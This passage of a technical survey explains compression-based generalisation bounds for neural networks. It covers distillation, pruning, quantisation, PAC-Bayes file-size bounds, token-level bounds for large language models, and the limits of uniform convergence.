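We can also use extra inputs to compare f and g directly. In *Generalization bounds via distillation* (Hsu, Ji and colleagues, 2021), the compressed network is a distilled one, meaning that training teaches it to copy the original's outputs. They compare outputs after the softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If f misclassifies an example, its share for the correct class is at most ½. Therefore

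true error of f ≤ 2 × (average distance between the shares of f and g) + 2 × (average share that g gives to wrong classes).

The last term involves only g, so a bound for simple networks applies to it. Measuring the distance between f and g requires no labels, so the inputs can come from unlabelled data or be generated by data augmentation. If the density of real inputs is everywhere at most κ times that of generated inputs, the average distance on real inputs is at most κ times the average on generated inputs.

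Hsu and colleagues give a method of generating inputs for which κ approaches 4. Half of the generated inputs are uniformly random, and the others are training inputs with Gaussian noise added. The theorem assumes that real inputs have a smooth density on a cube. The noise level is m^(−1/(2a+d)), where m is the number of training examples, d is the input dimension and a, at most 1, measures the density's smoothness. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and a = 1, the noise level is 0.996 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which is enough to obscure the image. Halving it would take about 10⁹²⁵ times as many training examples. Real images also lie near a low-dimensional surface, so they may not have a smooth density.

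The theorem still contains the complexity of f, but this term now shrinks as we generate more inputs, so we can reduce it with computation instead of labelled examples. The computation required can be extreme. If a norm-based bound on f is 10¹⁵, reducing that term to 1 takes about 10³⁰ times as many inputs.

In the experiments, the distilled networks had the same architecture as the originals but smaller weights. Training started from the original network and gradually increased a penalty on large norms. The originals, small residual networks, had test errors of 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.8% on MNIST. Distillation hardly changed these errors but lowered the generalisation bounds by a factor of nearly 10¹⁰, from about 10¹⁵ to a value still far above 1.

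Distillation also removed most of the bounds' dependence on width. Hsu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with six layers of 64, 256 or 1,024 neurons on MNIST. Before distillation, the margins divided by the complexity bound were close to zero and differed between widths. After distillation, they were much larger and nearly the same for all three widths. When a quarter of the training labels were random, the margins shrank considerably, as they should if they reflect generalisation.

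Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, point out that the bounds of Hsu and of Suzuki contain constants that nobody can compute. Their bound avoids these constants and the complexity of f. They fix f and a simpler surrogate network, then count how often the two predict different classes on separate unlabelled inputs. The true error of f is at most the surrogate's true error plus an upper confidence limit on the rate at which they disagree.

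The table shows their results when a counting bound covers the surrogate.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, test error | 0.89% | 14.95% |
| Surrogate, bound | 2.45% | 20.15% |
| Original, test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Original, bound | 3.45% | 35.06% |

These bounds are far from vacuous, but compressing the original network contributes little to them. For CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues trained a separate network on half of the training set, then used the other half to adjust it. The adjustment takes about 30 bytes to store, and they report that it improved the network only marginally, if at all. The bound on the surrogate is therefore close to an ordinary test on held-out labelled data.

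They also compared two language models with versions stored at four bits per weight. For each model, one four-bit version had a true error within about two percentage points of the original's. Transferring a bound from that version to the original therefore loosens it only slightly, but the four-bit models are still too large for a useful counting bound.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) similarly bounds a language model's loss by the loss of a simpler surrogate plus a measured loss from the replacement. In the other direction, *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) bounds the distilled network's generalisation gap using the original's gap and the divergence between the two training processes.

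### Narrowing the layers inside a proof

Hsu and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no extra inputs and covers every network with given norms. In the proof, they narrow each layer by sampling k neurons with probabilities proportional to the squared lengths of their outgoing weight vectors, and rescale those vectors so that the expected output is unchanged. If the outgoing matrix has Frobenius norm F, the expected squared error over all training inputs is at most F²/k times the total squared length of the layer's activations.

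Some draw does at least as well as this average. The proof fixes such a draw before moving to the next layer, so it doesn't have to average noise through an activation function. It also shrinks activations that become too long, as the proof of El Cheairi and colleagues does, but applies one shrinking factor to all training inputs together. If matrix i has stable rank r_i and receives signals from k_i sampled neurons or input coordinates, then

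root-mean-square error on the training inputs ≤ B × (product of the spectral norms) × Σ √(r_i/k_i).

The original width does not appear in the bound. For three matrices, each of stable rank 20, taking 720 samples per matrix limits the error to half the product of B and the three spectral norms.

The rescaling can create very large weights, because it turns an outgoing vector of length ℓ into one of length F²/(kℓ). To prevent this, Hsu and colleagues first delete outgoing vectors shorter than F/√(hk), where h is the width. The remaining vectors then have length at most F√(h/k) after rescaling. The deletion doubles the error bound, a factor the printed lemma omits, so the example needs 2,880 samples instead of 720. The proof also allows each sampled matrix to have a Frobenius norm √h times the original's, so it controls the norms less well than Maurey's sampling.

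The larger weights affect the generalisation bound only through logarithms, because the proof counts the weights of the narrow network. The complexity of the original class is at most of order

B × (product of the spectral norms) × (Σ r_i^(2/5))^(5/4) × (Σ ln F_i)^(1/4) / m^(1/4).

For the same three matrices, with B and all spectral norms equal to 1, this is 1.7 at 50,000 examples, without counting constants and further logarithms. In the experiments, the bound still varied with width, and it was much lower when the network was distilled first. Hsu and colleagues present this analysis partly as a cautionary tale.

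### Agreement over a whole region

The bound transfers most easily when f and g agree over a whole region that contains all the data. Suppose each class score differs by at most ε at every input in the region. If f misclassifies a new input, g has a margin of at most 2ε there. The counting theorem bounds how often this happens on new data by how often it happens in training, plus the usual gap. On any training example where g has a margin of at most 2ε, f has a margin of at most 4ε. Setting γ = 4ε gives

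true error of f ≤ training margin error of f at γ + √(q ln r / 2m),

where g has q parameters with r possible values each, and the small term for the failure probability is left out.

Wang and colleagues do not derive a generalisation bound from derivative matching, but we can combine their width limit with this inequality. Half of the permitted error, γ/8, goes to removing neurons and the other half to rounding the weights. For a fixed network with d inputs and L matrices, the guaranteed width is then of order

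K = (1/d!) × ( ln(16CLΛ/γ) / ln(ρ₀/R) )^d.

Here C depends on the size of the original's outgoing weights and activations, Λ limits how much errors grow in later layers, and ρ₀/R compares the radius where the power series converge with the radius of the inputs. With at least two hidden layers, q is of order LK², so the generalisation gap is of order

√(LK² ln r / m).

In the terms of *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), the description length of g, not that of f, controls how many examples are needed.

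The value of r depends on how finely we must round. If inputs and activations have size at most 1 and weights have size at most T, rounding each weight by at most η changes the output by at most about LKΛη. Keeping this change below γ/8 requires ln r to be of order ln(LKΛT/γ). The growth factor Λ must now bound growth in the compressed network, whose row sums can be much larger than the original's.

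For example, suppose a sigmoid network has two inputs, two classes, one hidden layer and no biases, its inputs and incoming weight vectors have length at most 1, and the absolute values of the outgoing weights for each class add up to at most 4. We can then choose ρ₀/R = 2, which makes C less than 10, so 171 neurons are enough for an error of 0.01. The compressed network has 684 weights. With 16 bits per weight, rounding adds an error of at most 0.015, so the total error is at most 0.025 and γ is 0.1. With 50,000 training examples, the gap is at most 0.28, however wide the original network is. Eight bits per weight would not be enough, because the rounding errors of 171 outgoing weights could add up to 2.7.

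A norm-based bound does about as well in this case. The limit of 4 on the outgoing weights gives a gap of order 4/(γ√m), or 0.18, ignoring constants. The compression bound is better at small margins, because it depends on γ only through logarithms. At γ = 0.01, 253 neurons and 20 bits per weight are enough, and the gap rises only to 0.37, while the norm-based expression rises to 1.8.

This advantage disappears with more layers. In the earlier example with two inputs and four hidden layers, derivative matching guaranteed a width of 1,176. Such a network with two outputs has about 4.2 million weights, so even at 16 bits per weight the bound on the gap is 21, or 2,100%. Bringing the bound down to 1 would take 23 million training examples.

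We can choose the width and precision after training, because a union bound over all pairs of whole numbers adds only about 16 to q ln r, which is about 7,600 in the example with 171 neurons. The original network's constants don't need a union bound, because they only determine which width and precision are enough. But these constants can get worse as the original network widens, which makes the bound worse too.

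## How large the bounds are on real networks

Derivative matching gave a useful bound for a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, but a vacuous one for a network with four. For networks that people use in practice, the smallest bounds come from counting bits instead of neurons. The methods behind these bounds keep the architecture, including the width of each layer, and reduce the number of bits needed to describe its weights.

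### From file size to an error bound

Suppose we store each possible compressed network as a string of bits, using a code in which no string is the beginning of another. For a network h with a string of L bits, let P(h) = 2^(−L). This is the probability that a series of fair coin tosses begins with that string. Since the tosses can't begin with two of the strings at once, the values of P(h) add up to at most 1. Wilson's version of the counting theorem then applies with ln(1/P(h)) = L ln 2, so the generalisation gap is at most

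√(L ln 2 / 2m),

apart from the small term for the failure probability. The limit of about 18,000 eight-bit parameters for CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to a file of about 18 kilobytes.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used a sharper formula by Olivier Catoni. In the simplest case the network makes no training errors. A classifier with true error e gets all m examples right with probability (1 − e)^m. Setting this equal to 2^(−L) gives

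e = 1 − exp(−L ln 2 / m),

which stays below 1 however large the file is. If the training error is Ê, the bound becomes

true error ≤ (1 − exp(−cÊ − L ln 2 / m)) / (1 − exp(−c)),

where we can choose the positive number c to make the bound as small as possible, at a negligible cost.

Zhou and colleagues first compressed LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights, trained on MNIST. They kept only 1.5% of the weights and stored each at four bits, and the compressed network took 8.1 KiB. Adding a little random noise to the remaining weights hardly affected accuracy, so their exact values carried some unnecessary information. Allowing for this reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB and gave an error bound of 46%. The bound applies to a network that adds fresh noise to its weights for every prediction.

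The ImageNet bound is for a MobileNet with half the usual number of channels. That width was set before training, so the narrowing was not part of the compression. Deleting 67% of the weights and rounding the rest gave an effective size of 350 KiB and an error bound of 96.5%. Guessing among 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%, so the bound is only just non-vacuous. The pruned network's measured error was 40%. The simpler square-root formula would have given a bound of 123%.

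### Image classifiers that fit in a few kilobytes

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the files much smaller by restricting training from the start. They write the list of all weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ holds the random initial weights, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter list of numbers. Training adjusts only w. Since θ₀ and P don't depend on the data, the file has to contain only w, rounded to a few values that training also chooses. The network has as many neurons and nonzero weights as before.

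| Data | Method | Effective size | Training error | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pruning and rounding | 6.23 KiB | Under 1% | 46% |
| MNIST | Random subspace | 0.38 KB | About 4% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random subspace | 1.2 KB | About 33% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet | Pruning and rounding | 350 KiB | 35% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet | Random subspace | 46.3 KB | About 74% | 94.1% |

Zhou and colleagues report the 35% training error. The other training errors follow from the sizes and bounds through Catoni's formula. These errors show that the networks with the best bounds can be poor classifiers. Choosing a network for its bound means accepting more training errors to get a smaller file. On ImageNet, the random subspace lowered the bound by 2.4 percentage points, but the training error roughly doubled.

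Better compression could still make such bounds useful. Zhou and colleagues consider an ImageNet network with 90% training accuracy, 70% test accuracy and an effective size of 30 KiB. Catoni's formula would give an upper bound of about 32% on its error, close to the 30% test error.

File size also depends on the structure of the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, every bound rose to 100%, because a network that fitted those labels needed a file larger than the training data. They also found that a convolutional network was more compressible than a fully connected one of the same size on ordinary pictures, but less compressible when they scrambled the pixels. Scrambling destroys the local patterns that convolutional filters detect.

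### From documents to tokens in language models

The counting theorem doesn't apply directly to language models because their loss has no upper limit. If a model gives the next token a probability p, its loss is −log₂ p bits. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solve this by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. With a 10% weight on the guess and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss can't exceed 19 bits, and the mixing adds at most about 0.15 bits to the loss on any token.

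They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on web pages. Their compression method, SubLoRA, requires each change to a weight matrix to have low rank and describes these changes by coordinates in a random subspace. The table gives losses in bits per token.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Bound | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank and random subspace (SubLoRA) | 12.12 | 10.53 |
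| Low rank only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training, then rounding | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | – | 15.62 |

The SubLoRA bound is non-vacuous, but the model it covers is very weak. Its perplexity is about 1,500, compared with 20 for the ordinary model, and it often produces ungrammatical text. Models with up to 849 million parameters had slightly lower bounds, between 11.95 and 12.10 bits.

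Such extreme compression was necessary because the theorem treated each document as one example, and a large model can have hundreds of times more parameters than there are documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an example instead. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows this dependence as long as the difference between the actual and expected loss on the next token averages zero, given the preceding text.

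This makes ordinary rounding of the weights sufficient. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B, stored at two to four bits per weight, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. At two bits per weight, the model takes up 140 billion bits. With the same 10% mixing and a vocabulary of 32,000, the gap is at most about 3.6 bits per token, compared with a loss of 15 bits per token for uniform guessing.

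However, the theorem covers a narrower kind of generalisation. It bounds the expected loss when we resample the next token after each context in the data, not the loss on new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is still a meaningful test because many different tokens can follow most contexts.

### Why larger language models can have smaller bounds

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, study models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a fixed computing budget. Their bound also takes account of how much the loss varies. Let C be the file size in bits, times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens. For a vocabulary of V tokens,

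true loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C + loss from rounding,

where Σ measures the variation and all losses are in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The largest term is now proportional to C instead of √C, which helps when C is small.

For an example model with three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound on the gap between training and test loss is about 1.8 nats per token. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound on test loss is about 3.8, compared with a loss of about 11 for uniform guessing. The bound was also evaluated at four bits per weight for the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It fell as the models grew, but the largest model was left out because it did not round properly.

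This improvement comes from the smaller terms. By the fitted formula, Σ falls from 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion, which lowers the bound by about 0.16 nats. But C stays the same at a fixed number of bits per weight, because tokens grow in proportion to parameters. The terms that depend only on C and V add up to about 2 nats at every size.

For those terms to shrink, the file must grow more slowly than the training set. Finzi and colleagues estimate the information in a model by adding up how far the loss at each training step was above the final loss. This estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. But it is not the length of an actual file, and it is smaller than four-bit storage only once a model reaches 20 to 30 billion parameters.

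### Describing the training instead of the weights

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) gives a valid code whose length doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters. The code describes how to repeat the model's training. The model, called the student, generates candidate training texts from its own predictions. A teacher model, which learns from real data, picks one so that the chosen text is distributed as if the teacher had generated it. The student trains on that text, and the process repeats. The code records only which candidate was chosen at each step. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the candidates and repeat the training without the teacher.

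A choice takes few bits to record when the student's probabilities are already close to the teacher's. If the student gives heads a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 60%, recording a particular toss with the student's probabilities takes one bit. Selecting a toss with the teacher's distribution takes only 0.029 bits on average, if we select many tosses together. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The length of the file is approximately the sum of these divergences over the training run, plus a few bits for each batch.

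For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the file takes about one bit per parameter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and Σ = 0.3, the gap in Finzi and colleagues' formula is at most about 0.7 nats. At four bits per parameter the limit would be 2.1 nats, even if rounding to four bits did no harm. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for language models with a billion parameters.

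Their bounds also fall as the models grow. With the smallest models excluded, the bits per parameter decline as a power of model size. If this trend continues, the bound on the gap will approach zero. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones even have shorter files in total. Width and parameter count therefore don't reliably show how much information a trained network contains.

The generalisation bound covers only the student, not the teacher. It needs only the file's length, but finding that length requires running the whole teacher–student training. Producing the file itself would usually take far too long, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence.

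*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the search for such bounds to training where a program can check the model's answers.

### Deleting the smallest weights

Zhou and colleagues measured the size of the file left after pruning a particular network. In *Generalization Bounds for MBP via Sparse Matrix Sketching*, Guha, Dubey and Huo (2023) instead try to predict the effect of magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights. They assume that the trained weights in each layer are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance Ψ. Their algorithm deletes a weight of value a with probability exp(−a²/(dΨ)), where a larger d means more pruning.

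Under this assumption, the algorithm deletes a share s = √(d/(d + 2)) of the weights, and these weights account for a fraction s³ of the squared Frobenius norm. With d = 1, it deletes 58% of the weights but removes only 19% of the squared norm.

The proof then uses the product of spectral norms to bound the error as it passes through the layers, as in the truncation proof. For large square matrices of this kind, the spectral norm of the deleted part is about s^1.5 times that of the original. The perturbation formula for L layers allows a relative change of at most 1/L. In a network with five layers, this limits s to about 34%, far below the pruning levels engineers use.

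To count the remaining parameters, Guha and colleagues multiply each sparse matrix by a random matrix on either side. They can recover the sparse matrix from the smaller dense one this produces, so they don't need to count the positions of the nonzero entries separately. On CIFAR-10, their bound was at least ten million times smaller than three norm-based bounds. However, dividing a value such as the 10¹⁵ that Arora and colleagues found for VGG-19 by ten million would still leave a vacuous bound. The result covers only the pruned network.

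### Norm-based bounds that grow with more data

A bound that is too large could still be informative if it rose and fell with the true error. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested this by varying the number of training examples. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, with a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

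The test error fell as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, while the bounds of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With sixteen times as many examples, the test error would fall to 30% of its earlier value and the bounds would grow more than sixfold. The bounds grew because the product of the spectral norms increased about in proportion to m, which outweighed the √m in the denominator.

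The size of this effect depends on how the network is trained. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds did fall, but only as m^(−0.23), while the test error fell as m^(−0.44). At a fixed number of examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds about a hundredfold.

Larger comparisons found similar failures. In 2019, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. Many norm-based measures predicted generalisation poorly, and one based on the product of spectral norms tended to be larger for the networks that generalised better. Measures of how well a network tolerates changes to its weights did best. Dziugaite and colleagues objected in 2020 that good average results can hide failures. For every measure they examined, they found some change in the training conditions for which it wrongly predicted whether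 generalisation would improve or worsen.

### When uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the proof technique behind nearly all these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training and true error for every network in a class at once. The class can be as small as the set of networks that training might produce, but they construct cases in which even that set is too large to give a useful bound.

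Their simplest case is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label y (+1 or −1), and a much larger number D of random noise coordinates, whose squares add up to about 32. After one gradient step from zero, the signal contributes 4y to the output for any input. On a new input, the noise adds a random amount of typical size 32√(m/D), or 0.32 if D is 10,000 times m, so the classifier is almost always right.

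On a training input, the classifier's stored copy of that input's noise adds about 32y, which raises the output to 36y. If we reverse the sign of all the noise coordinates in the training set but keep the signals and labels, the output becomes 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet the reversed training set is exactly as likely as the original. A bound that holds for all likely training sets and all the classifiers learned from them must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1.

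They found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to separate points on two spheres of slightly different radius. The network's error on new points was small, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere, it misclassified all the moved points.

The argument does not rule out bounds on a compressed network. Deleting the noise weights from the linear classifier leaves only a few parameters, so the counting theorem gives a small bound. A code for the original classifier would be too long because it would also have to describe the noise weights. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression may improve bounds for deep networks because it removes such noise.

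The bound is hard to transfer to the original classifier, and they prove that uniform convergence cannot do this here. An argument that requires the two classifiers to agree over a whole input region also fails, because the classifiers disagree on the reversed training inputs. But the classifiers agree on almost every new input, so comparing them on fresh unlabelled data, as Bazinet and colleagues do, would transfer the bound.

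These constructions don't show that uniform convergence fails for every network, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that it might still work when training includes weight decay. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that their result is compatible with the classical theorem that a learnable problem must have uniform convergence. The theorem concerns all possible data distributions, while their examples concern one training method on one distribution.

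### What a bound adds to a held-out test

Held-out data measures a network's error far more accurately than these bounds do, but Zhou and colleagues see a bound as evidence that the property it is based on, here compressibility, is relevant to generalisation.

A bound can fail to explain generalisation if it depends on part of the data in advance. Lotfi and colleagues lowered their CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 16.6% by first training an ordinary network on some of the examples, then describing only later changes to it. The best bounds came from making almost no changes. As with the surrogate of Bazinet and colleagues, computing the bound was then much like testing the first network on held-out examples, and it did not explain why that network had generalised.

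When the code is fixed before anyone sees the data, the bound must account for everything the network learned. A short file then rules out memorisation as the reason for a low training error. Zhou and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a training method tends to overfit, the networks it produces must contain at least a certain amount of information on average, which limits how far any code can compress them.

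A bound can also predict how generalisation will change. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the file grew, and the bound was lowest after about one pass. The bound thus predicted, from the training run alone, that further passes would lead to overfitting.

These bounds still rely on measured compressibility and don't explain it. Finzi and colleagues estimate a model's information content from the shape of its loss curve, and they note that they cannot explain why the curve has that shape.
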